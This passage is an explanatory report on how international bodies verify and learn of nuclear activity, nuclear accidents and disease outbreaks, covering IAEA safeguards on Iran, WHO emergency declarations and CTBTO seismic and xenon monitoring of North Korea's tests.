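After six years of questions, the IAEA still had no explanation from Iran that it considered credible. On 12 June 2025 its Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these places amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board based this finding on old material and unanswered questions, and did not claim that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

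### Monitoring under the 2015 agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it in gas form. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors gained instruments that measured enrichment continuously inside the plant. They could also monitor uranium from the ore mill onwards and count the main parts of every new centrifuge, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed a secret supply of both uranium and machines.

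The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the enrichment limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran ended the agreement's extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's cameras went on recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. It removed 27 cameras in June 2022, after the IAEA's Board of Governors had criticised it.

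Inspectors still regularly visited the declared enrichment plants, so they knew how much uranium Iran was enriching and to what level, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making. The IAEA director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) confirms that the agency cannot give any figure for Iran's centrifuges because it has had no access to the workshops since February 2021. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the machines more than four years before the war.

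### What inspectors can account for now

On the day of the Board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next morning, 13 June 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had prepared its strikes for months, so the timing alone does not show that the Board's vote caused them.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on steps for resuming inspections. Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants. The Board then passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit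 only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began. The most dangerous part was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had missed about 17 consecutive monthly checks of this material.

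No one outside Iran can say for certain where this uranium is. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Some was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite pictures in early 2026 showed vehicles regularly passing the entrance. The whole 440.9 kg would weigh about 650 kg as a gas compound, without containers, so one lorry could carry it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material.

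If Iran let inspectors back in, they would have to find every container of uranium, weigh it and sample the contents. Where a strike had burst or buried containers, they would have to estimate the loss, and a false claim that uranium had been destroyed would be hard to disprove. Even a complete count of the uranium would not show how many centrifuges Iran had built since 2021, or whether some were in a plant it had never declared.

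*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Iran's argument that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran has also complained that the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers leading the case against Iran answered in November that no technical obstacle remains. The damage may well make some halls unsafe, and a government at war has reason to fear that a list of locations could be used to choose targets. But damage does not explain why inspectors cannot enter plants that were not bombed. The IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not agree.

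### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board. The Board's 35 member states decide by majority vote whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. If it has, the IAEA's Statute directs the Board to report the breach to the Security Council and call on the state to remedy it. Safeguards agreements also set a lower test, which lets the Board go to the Council if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. A government therefore cannot escape a report simply by shutting inspectors out. The Board relied on both grounds in its June 2026 resolution on Iran, which has the same title as the director general's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

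The IAEA can do little more than withdraw technical help or suspend a country's membership rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, but nine of its fifteen members must vote for them, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them.

| State | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
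| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | Demanded full disclosure; sanctions were already in force |
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | Asked it to stay in the NPT; imposed sanctions in 2006, the year of its first test |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | June 2011 | Took no action |
| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Met in October 2026 |

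The Board took 15 months to send its latest report on Iran to the UN Security Council because it had left the timing open. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to send the report, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which describes action by the Council as unlikely. Russia also disputed the legality of the October meeting, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), which reports from the Iranian side.

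Russia and China had already used their veto in mid-September to block the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, which eleven members of the Security Council supported. Russia argued that the Council's authority over Iran's nuclear programme had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The veto did not depend on whether the inspectors were right. Russia and China had voted for sanctions on Iran in 2006, when their relations with the West were better.

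Inspectors can also lose access when a state is reported. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* recounts that in November 2024 Iran had just agreed to stop enriching to 60 per cent when the Board censured it, and that it responded by starting up more advanced centrifuges. The removal of the cameras in 2022 and the end of the Cairo agreement in 2025 also followed Board resolutions. The Board therefore has to weigh a public finding against the information it might lose. However, staying silent to protect access teaches a government that threatening the inspectors works.

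### Do safeguards deter cheating?

Defenders of safeguards argue that inspections deter some governments and slow others down. Most governments known to have cheated built secret plants, although diverting declared material would often have been cheaper. Iraq, for example, spent billions of dollars and employed thousands of people on its secret programme. This suggests that inspections made diversion unattractive, but two facts weaken this evidence. Iraq had enough declared material for at most about one bomb, and any government that diverted material without being caught would be missing from the known cases.

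There is better evidence that inspections delay weapons programs. While inspectors watched Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002, North Korea left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage. It began to extract their plutonium soon after expelling the inspectors. Iran also kept to its enrichment limits while the 2015 agreement was working. But both governments were getting something in return, and their restraint ended when the bargains failed. The inspectors contributed by letting each side see that the other was keeping its word, and both bargains would have been unlikely without that.

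Sceptics reply that safeguards work only where governments cooperate. North Korea, Syria and Iran each stopped cooperating when the questions became serious, and the IAEA could not force them to give inspectors access. In most of these cases, the first evidence also came from outside the IAEA. A defector exposed Iraq's magnets, exiles revealed Natanz, Israeli agents took the Iranian documents, and the IAEA heard about the Syrian reactor after it had been destroyed. North Korea's was the only case that began with the inspectors' own samples.

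Inspectors need access more than they need honest declarations. North Korea made a false declaration but let inspectors in, apparently without realising how much they could learn from traces of plutonium. Iran obstructed the search for undeclared uranium, but inspectors still found particles. Governments sometimes grant access under pressure, as Iraq did in 2002. Inspectors can also check what intelligence services tell them, which mattered a great deal when the Niger documents turned out to be forged.

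Refusing an inspection can also be informative. North Korea refused one in 1993, more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test, which gave other governments ample warning. Their failure to agree on a response is more to blame for what followed than the inspectors are.

Counting cases cannot settle how well inspections work, because the count leaves out governments that were deterred from cheating. Suppose twenty governments are tempted to divert nuclear material. A strong inspectorate deters eighteen of them and catches one of the other two. A weak one deters five and catches ten of the other fifteen. The weak inspectorate catches ten times as many governments, but it also misses five, while the strong one misses only one.

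President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Inspections may explain part of the difference, but so may the cost of a bomb, export controls and protection by powerful allies. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the 1970s. Taiwan halted its programme that decade but secretly resumed it, and the United States got it shut down permanently only in 1988, after its nuclear scientist Chang Hsien-yi defected. In both countries, American pressure seems to have mattered more than fear of being caught by inspectors.

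## How do states learn of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks abroad?

After a reactor accident or at the start of an epidemic, other countries may have only hours or days to protect themselves. They depend mainly on the affected government to tell them, and two agreements oblige it to do so: a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents and the WHO's International Health Regulations.

The international systems for reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks both work less well than hoped. Japan reported the Fukushima accident within hours, but other governments struggled for weeks to get the details. The WHO now declares disease emergencies much faster than it did in 2014, yet outbreaks still spread for weeks or months before anyone identifies them.

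### The duty to report a nuclear accident

In April 1986 no treaty specifically required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) introduced such a requirement. Member states adopted it five months after the accident, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after the first three had agreed to be bound.

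The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, shipments of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in medicine and industry, and nuclear batteries in spacecraft. A government must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and enough of it may cross a border to affect another country's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where. It must then supply any information that helps them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather and its own radiation readings.

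The duty to report "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and the government that had the accident judges whether it matters abroad. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear-weapon states have said they would report those voluntarily.

Each member names an office that can be reached at any hour. Since 2005, the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna has received members' reports. Its duty officers confirm that a message is genuine, ask for missing details and pass the information to other governments through a secure website. If they hear of an accident from another source, they can ask the government concerned about it and offer help. They have no right to enter the country, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident.

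### What one step on the event scale means

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that the public could tell a minor fault from a disaster. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

The scale rates large releases by converting everything that escaped into an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of decays per second). A release of hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels is level 5, thousands to tens of thousands is level 6, and anything well above that is level 7. Lower ratings depend more on the doses people received and on how many layers of protection failed.

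The country where the event happened chooses its level on the scale, and it has an obvious reason to start low. A more basic problem with using the scale as a warning is that a rating describes what has already happened. A neighbouring country deciding whether to hand out iodine pills needs to know what radioactive material may still escape.

### How the system performed at Fukushima

The earthquake struck Japan at 14.46 on 11 March 2011 (06.46 in Vienna). The IAEA's emergency centre heard about it an hour and a half later from the agency's own earthquake specialists and contacted the Japanese authorities. By 12.45 Vienna time, the IAEA could announce that Japan had reported an emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese government had declared it less than two hours earlier, so the basic notification worked.

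The details came much more slowly. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for better information and flew to Tokyo within a week. At the time, the IAEA emergency centre's job was to pass on what Japan had confirmed, and it made no forecasts of its own. Other governments made their own forecasts from the information they had. On 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, although Japan had evacuated people within 20 km. The American advice rested partly on a mistaken belief that a pool of used fuel had run dry.

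Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4. France's nuclear regulator put it at level 6 on 15 March. Japan raised its own rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April, after most of the radioactive material had escaped. The plant's operator, TEPCO, did not confirm until May that fuel had melted in three reactors. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

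The final rating also exposed a flaw in the scale, which stops at level 7. Japanese agencies estimated the release at between 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, against about 5.2 million for Chernobyl. Chernobyl's release was therefore about 8 to 14 times larger, a difference of roughly one level, but both accidents are rated 7.

In September 2011 the IAEA's members agreed that the emergency centre should also assess accidents and forecast how they might develop. This helps governments without their own reactor specialists. But the forecasts depend on data from the plant, which only the operator and its government can provide.

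### Lost and stolen material

Radioactive material can also go missing without an accident at a plant. In January 2023, a caesium capsule smaller than a pea fell off a lorry in Western Australia, and searchers found it beside a desert road about a week after the alarm. The IAEA has run the Incident and Trafficking Database for such cases since 1995. Governments report losses, thefts and smuggling to it, and other governments can then tell their border guards what to look for.

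Members reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 730 of them were thefts or attempted thefts, and that nearly 70 per cent of thefts in the past decade happened during authorised transport. According to Physics Today, 359 incidents, or nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. About 68 per cent probably did not, and the intent was unclear in the other 24 per cent. Of the 147 incidents reported for 2024, the IAEA (2025) classed three as probably involving trafficking or malicious use.

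These figures are a poor measure of how much material criminals have. Reporting is voluntary, and all 189 incidents in 2019 came from 36 countries, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. The database has about 145 members. Some of the countries that reported nothing will have lost nothing, but others may keep such bad records that they never notice a loss. So a country with a conscientious regulator can look worse than one with no regulator.

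### When a government must report an outbreak

Until 2007, governments had to tell the WHO only about cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new and deadly lung disease, showed that such a list is of little use against an unknown virus. In 2005, states rewrote the International Health Regulations to cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. The regulations bind almost every country.

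A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new type of human influenza always requires a report. For other events, health officials work through the four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

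If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Suppose four health workers at one hospital die of an unexplained fever within four days. The deaths are serious and such a cluster is unusual, so the government must notify the WHO even before a laboratory has identified the virus. A cholera outbreak in an inland town where cholera returns every rainy season may also be serious. But if it is no worse than usual and unlikely to reach another country, only one answer is yes and the government doesn't have to notify the WHO.

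Governments that keep quiet usually do so because they fear that foreigners will cancel flights and stop buying their country's meat. Under the fourth question, that fear counts as a yes, which makes it a reason to report.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report after receiving it, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, which makes three days at most. Local clinics and provincial offices must also pass on what they know "immediately". However, these time limits only start once someone suspects an unusual disease, and a nurse may at first mistake it for malaria.

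### When the WHO hears it from someone else

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations allows the WHO to act on unofficial information from sources such as a newspaper, a foreign laboratory or a doctor's online post. The WHO must first ask the government concerned whether the report is true. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has. Governments must also report cases that arrive from abroad, so neighbouring countries may report an epidemic that the affected country has not disclosed.

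The WHO finds much of its information about outbreaks by scanning public sources. Its Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system collects news reports and other public material in many languages and sorts them by disease and place. Analysts then decide which reports to follow up. One source is ProMED, an email service that doctors and vets have used to share news of outbreaks since 1994. Most items turn out to be duplicates, rumours or ordinary seasonal illness, so analysts' time is the main constraint.

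The WHO normally does not share what a government tells it in confidence with other countries until the disease has spread abroad or the WHO has declared an emergency. This makes it easier for a health ministry to ask for advice before it is sure of the facts, but it also means the WHO may know of an outbreak before neighboring countries do.

### Declaring an international emergency

The WHO's main alert is the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response.

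The director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the government of the affected country. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. The committee normally also advises on what countries should do. The government may present its case to the committee but cannot veto or postpone the decision. The resulting recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

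Proposals for reporting serious AI incidents borrow from both the nuclear and the health system, which differ in several ways.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A release that may affect another country's safety | Two yes answers out of four, or one case of certain diseases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify |
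| Unofficial reports | The IAEA may ask, with no set deadline for a reply | The WHO may ask, and the government must reply within 24 hours |
| Who sets the alert level | The country where it happened | The WHO's director-general |
| Right to enter the country | None | None |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

The health rules are stronger on paper, but outbreaks are harder to detect than nuclear accidents. A reactor's operator knows within minutes that something has gone badly wrong, and other countries' instruments soon detect a large radioactive release. An epidemic begins with a few sick people whose symptoms look like those of a common illness. A health ministry may therefore report an outbreak months late without breaking any rule, because it did not know about it.

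### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013 with a small boy in a Guinean village. Local health workers suspected other diseases, and a French laboratory did not identify Ebola until 21 March 2014. Guinea notified the WHO two days later. By the end of March, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic's spread unprecedented, but a WHO spokesman publicly disputed this. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the notification. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

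In 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking reviewed the WHO's response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and found its delay in declaring an international emergency unjustified. WHO staff in the region had warned of the danger, but their superiors were reluctant to challenge governments that played the epidemic down. The panel also blamed the lack of an alert level below a full emergency. It recommended creating one and rewarding countries that report outbreaks early.

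In December 2019 hospitals in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent internal notice, which soon leaked. The WHO learned of the outbreak from open sources the next day, when its Beijing office found a public statement on the commission's website and its scanning system picked up a ProMED post about the same cases. It asked China for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours that the regulations allow.

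That delay lasted a day or two, and the later ones were longer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but nobody published the sequence until a team in Shanghai did on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China.

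The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, published its review in May 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. It also found that most governments did little in February and acted only after the WHO called the outbreak a "pandemic" on 11 March, although the term had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time. An earlier declaration might therefore not have led governments to act sooner.

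The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators into a country at short notice. Sending investigators at short notice would have given the WHO access closer to that of IAEA inspectors.

### Why governments delay

Reporting an outbreak immediately hurts a country's economy, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. When India reported plague in the city of Surat in 1994, airlines cancelled flights and importers refused Indian goods. The outbreak killed fewer than 60 people, but estimates of India's losses run to about $2 billion. During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, according to the Stocking panel. After South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in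 November 2021, dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days.

A hypothetical case shows why a government might choose not to report an outbreak. The government can stop the outbreak with foreign help, but reporting it will cost $400 million in lost trade. If it stays silent, the outbreak has a four in five chance of dying out at no cost and a one in five chance of growing and costing the country $1 billion. The expected cost of silence to the country is $200 million, half the cost of reporting. But if a large outbreak would also cost the rest of the world $20 billion, silence exposes other countries to an expected loss of $4 billion.

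Other countries could change the government's choice by promising it a little over $200 million in compensation, which would be cheap for them. They could also make silence riskier. If a government caught hiding an outbreak would lose $500 million in trade because importers no longer believed anything it said, reporting would be cheaper than silence once the chance of exposure rose above two in five. Perhaps the best argument for scanning open sources is that it makes concealment less attractive, even when the government learns of the outbreak first.

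Local officials face the same choice about whether to report. A hospital director who reports a strange pneumonia may anger the mayor, and the mayor may fear the national government's reaction. A reporting deadline that binds only the national government does little to ease these pressures.

States have less reason to hide a nuclear accident because other countries would soon measure the fallout. An operator can still gain by withholding details that affect lawsuits, share prices and the future of its other plants. This is consistent with Fukushima, where Japan reported the emergency quickly but the plant's operator, TEPCO, took two months to confirm the meltdowns.

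### The amended regulations

WHO members agreed on changes to the health regulations in June 2024, and these have applied in most countries since 19 September 2025. The most visible change is a new top level of alert, the pandemic emergency. A disease qualifies if it passes the test for an ordinary international emergency and meets four further conditions. It must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and seriously disrupting society or the economy. It must also need rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

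The Stocking panel had wanted a lower level of alert, but during the negotiations states turned down an "early action alert" for events that do not yet amount to an emergency. The new level may help prompt governments to act once a disease is widespread, but it does not make the first warning come any earlier.

The amendments also gave the WHO little more power over a reluctant government. If a government refuses the WHO's help, the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, provided the danger is great enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks every change to the text, shows that the earlier wording was "may". The WHO still has no right under the amendments to send in investigators. A new committee of member states will follow how countries apply the rules, but it can only advise and support them.

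Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed approval from their parliaments first and would then withdraw their rejections. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected mainly on sovereignty grounds. All eleven must still follow the older regulations, including the duty to notify, but they have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a level of alert.

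Even an earlier alert may not help if nobody acts on it. The WHO declared mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, an international emergency in 2022 and again in August 2024. According to *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026), Clark's panel found in October 2026 that signs of rising case numbers and a new variant in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo) in 2023 had drawn little response until the second declaration. Richer countries had received vaccines after the first declaration, but DR Congo had not. The panel would rather pay for local clinics and community health workers, who can stop an outbreak where it starts. That would also address the weakest part of the notification system, the time it takes for anyone to recognise the disease.

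### The test in 2026

The first big test of the amended regulations came within eight months. On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in eastern DR Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators reached the area on 13 May. Two days later the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment (WHO, 2026).

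The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 17 May. He was the first director-general to do so before convening the Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him that this was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

| Outbreak | Probable start | WHO learns of it | Emergency declared | Days from learning to declaring |
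|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | Late 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

The WHO's part of the delay has shrunk by more than 90% since 2014, although Ebola was a familiar threat by 2026 and easier to judge than a new virus. The time that news of the outbreak took to reach the WHO hardly changed between the two Ebola epidemics. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) describes a Red Cross report of widespread fear in Mongbwalu after a series of deaths from 30 March onwards. Nobody has confirmed that those people had Ebola, but genetic analysis suggests that the virus was circulating from February, and doctors attributed several early cases to malaria and other common diseases.

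The first laboratory tests made things worse by wrongly finding no Ebola. A laboratory in the provincial capital, Bunia, tested 20 samples with its standard test, which was designed for the more common Zaire species of the virus. The only laboratory in the country that could test for the Bundibugyo species was 1,700 km away in Kinshasa, and the samples had to leave a war zone to get there. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that the WHO had been a little late. Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' surveillance but does not replace it (Anderson, 2026, *WHO*). Both had a point. The WHO reacted quickly once it knew, but warnings that depend on surveillance in a province at war will often be late.

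Uganda did much better with the same virus. An infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May, and a community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May. The ministry registered the event that day and completed its early response two days later. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. Uganda met all three parts. In an earlier study of 41 events in five countries, 54 per cent met the target for detection, 71 per cent for notification and 49 per cent for response.

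Ugandan health officials led this review of their own work, so it is probably somewhat generous. Uganda also had an easier task, since timing began when the first case arrived, and it had heard informally about suspected cases across the border. Still, it had only 20 confirmed cases by 8 July, five of them infected locally, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new ones after 16 July. The country had spent nearly twenty years building laboratories and response teams after earlier outbreaks.

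The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic in DR Congo. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In the three weeks before that, 452 of the 720 deaths were outside treatment centres, so health workers were still finding many patients too late. Travellers had also carried the virus to Kenya and Nigeria, and the emergency remained in force.

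Other countries' reactions in May gave countries no more reason to report outbreaks early. In WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros advised every country to keep its borders open and said that closures push travellers onto unmonitored routes. By 20 May the United States had barred citizens of DR Congo and Uganda from entering, even though Uganda had announced its first case on the day its laboratory confirmed it.

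## Can a sensor network detect what a state does not report?

Sensors can detect some events that a government would rather keep secret, if they leave a physical trace that crosses borders, as a nuclear explosion usually does. States set up the International Monitoring System to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors before the first one. The system is much less reliable at detecting very small explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020 which, if it happened, was too small for the network to identify.

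### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the system, which will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. By February 2026, 307 of them had passed certification.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the instruments record | Where the explosion would be |
|---|---|---|---|
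| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Under water |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80, plus 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases | In the atmosphere, or leaking from underground or under water |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor all the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres under water. About half of the radionuclide stations are also meant to measure radioactive gases, which matter most for detecting underground tests.

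The system doesn't need access to the site of an explosion, but it does need countries willing to host stations. Each station digitally signs its data, and detectors show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. These measures can expose false data but cannot stop a host from withholding data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for days. Russia responded that sending data was voluntary.

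### From a tremor to a bulletin

Explosions and earthquakes send out P-waves, which squeeze the rock as they pass, and slower S-waves, which shake it from side to side. In the earth's crust, P-waves travel at about 6 km a second and S-waves at about 3.5 km a second. If the S-waves reach a station 36 seconds after the P-waves, the source is about 300 km away. With readings from several stations, a computer can search for the place and time that best fit all the arrivals.

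CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains how waveform data becomes a report to governments. Computers publish a first list of events within an hour, using data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. They then request data from auxiliary stations near each event and add infrasound data, which arrives later because sound travels slowly through air. Improved lists follow after four and six hours.

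Analysts then review every event on the third list. They delete false events, separate ones that the computer has merged, and search for any it missed. They add about 20 per cent of the events in their own bulletin by hand, according to *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023). An event needs readings from at least three primary stations to enter the final version, the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

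Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that the CTBTO's computers listed 1.27 million events between June 1999 and May 2023, and that the final bulletins contained 760,000, or nearly 90 a day. They also report that the number of analysts has grown much more slowly than the workload. The bulletin is now due within ten days, and the deadline will shrink to two days if the treaty enters into force.

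A last automatic step screens out natural events. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so it makes large P-waves and small S-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the S-waves are usually larger. Depth also helps, since nobody can set off a bomb 50 km underground. But the screening clears only about a third of events as natural. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham classify 35 per cent as too small to consider and 19 per cent as having too little data. The remaining 14 per cent, or about a dozen of the 90 events a day, have enough data but don't look clearly natural. Most of these will be mining blasts or unusual earthquakes.

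### Why seismic data cannot prove that a blast was nuclear

Seismic waves show that an explosion happened, where it happened and roughly how strong it was. Enough conventional explosives would produce much the same waves as a nuclear bomb, so proof that the explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactivity.

The best evidence of an underground nuclear test is xenon, a gas that splitting atoms produce in several radioactive forms. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracked rock and drift for thousands of kilometres without sticking to surfaces or washing out in rain. It may take weeks to emerge, often when falling air pressure draws it out of the ground, and it decays in the meantime. Half of any xenon-133 decays every 5.25 days, so only about one part in 1,400 is left after 55 days.

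Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon, as nuclear explosions do. According to *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017), the monitoring station at Takasaki in Japan recorded unusually high levels six times in 2015, none of them from North Korea. To tell a bomb from a reactor, analysts can compare the amounts of different xenon isotopes, because a bomb makes them all at once and a reactor makes them over months. They also use weather records to work out where the air came from.

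### North Korea's six tests

The magnitudes below are the CTBTO's. The yields are in kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and are the preferred estimates from Voytan, Lay and colleagues' *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, which also compiles the range of earlier estimates.

| Test | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Range of earlier estimates | Xenon at the network's stations |
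|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | Yes, after two weeks |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1–10.5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 13.2 | 7.5–32.5 | Yes, after about 55 days |
| January 2016 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 2–24.4 | Possibly, after six weeks |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 18.8 | 3–115 | None reported |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 215–250 | 30–300 | None |

The seismic stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests quickly. In 2006, with only about 60 per cent of the network working, governments had a first automatic analysis in less than two hours. In 2013 they had data before North Korea announced the test. The location estimates became more precise as the number of stations grew and the tests got bigger. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives an area of 880 square kilometres for the 2006 test, based on 22 stations, and 181 square kilometres for the 2013 test, based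 on 96. By 2017 the area was down to 109 square kilometres. That year the network also detected a second, much smaller event eight and a half minutes after the blast, which analysts now think was the collapse of the cavity the bomb had made.

Yields are far less certain. Voytan and colleagues fit the six tests with a simple formula, which uses American magnitudes that run 0.2 higher than the CTBTO's:

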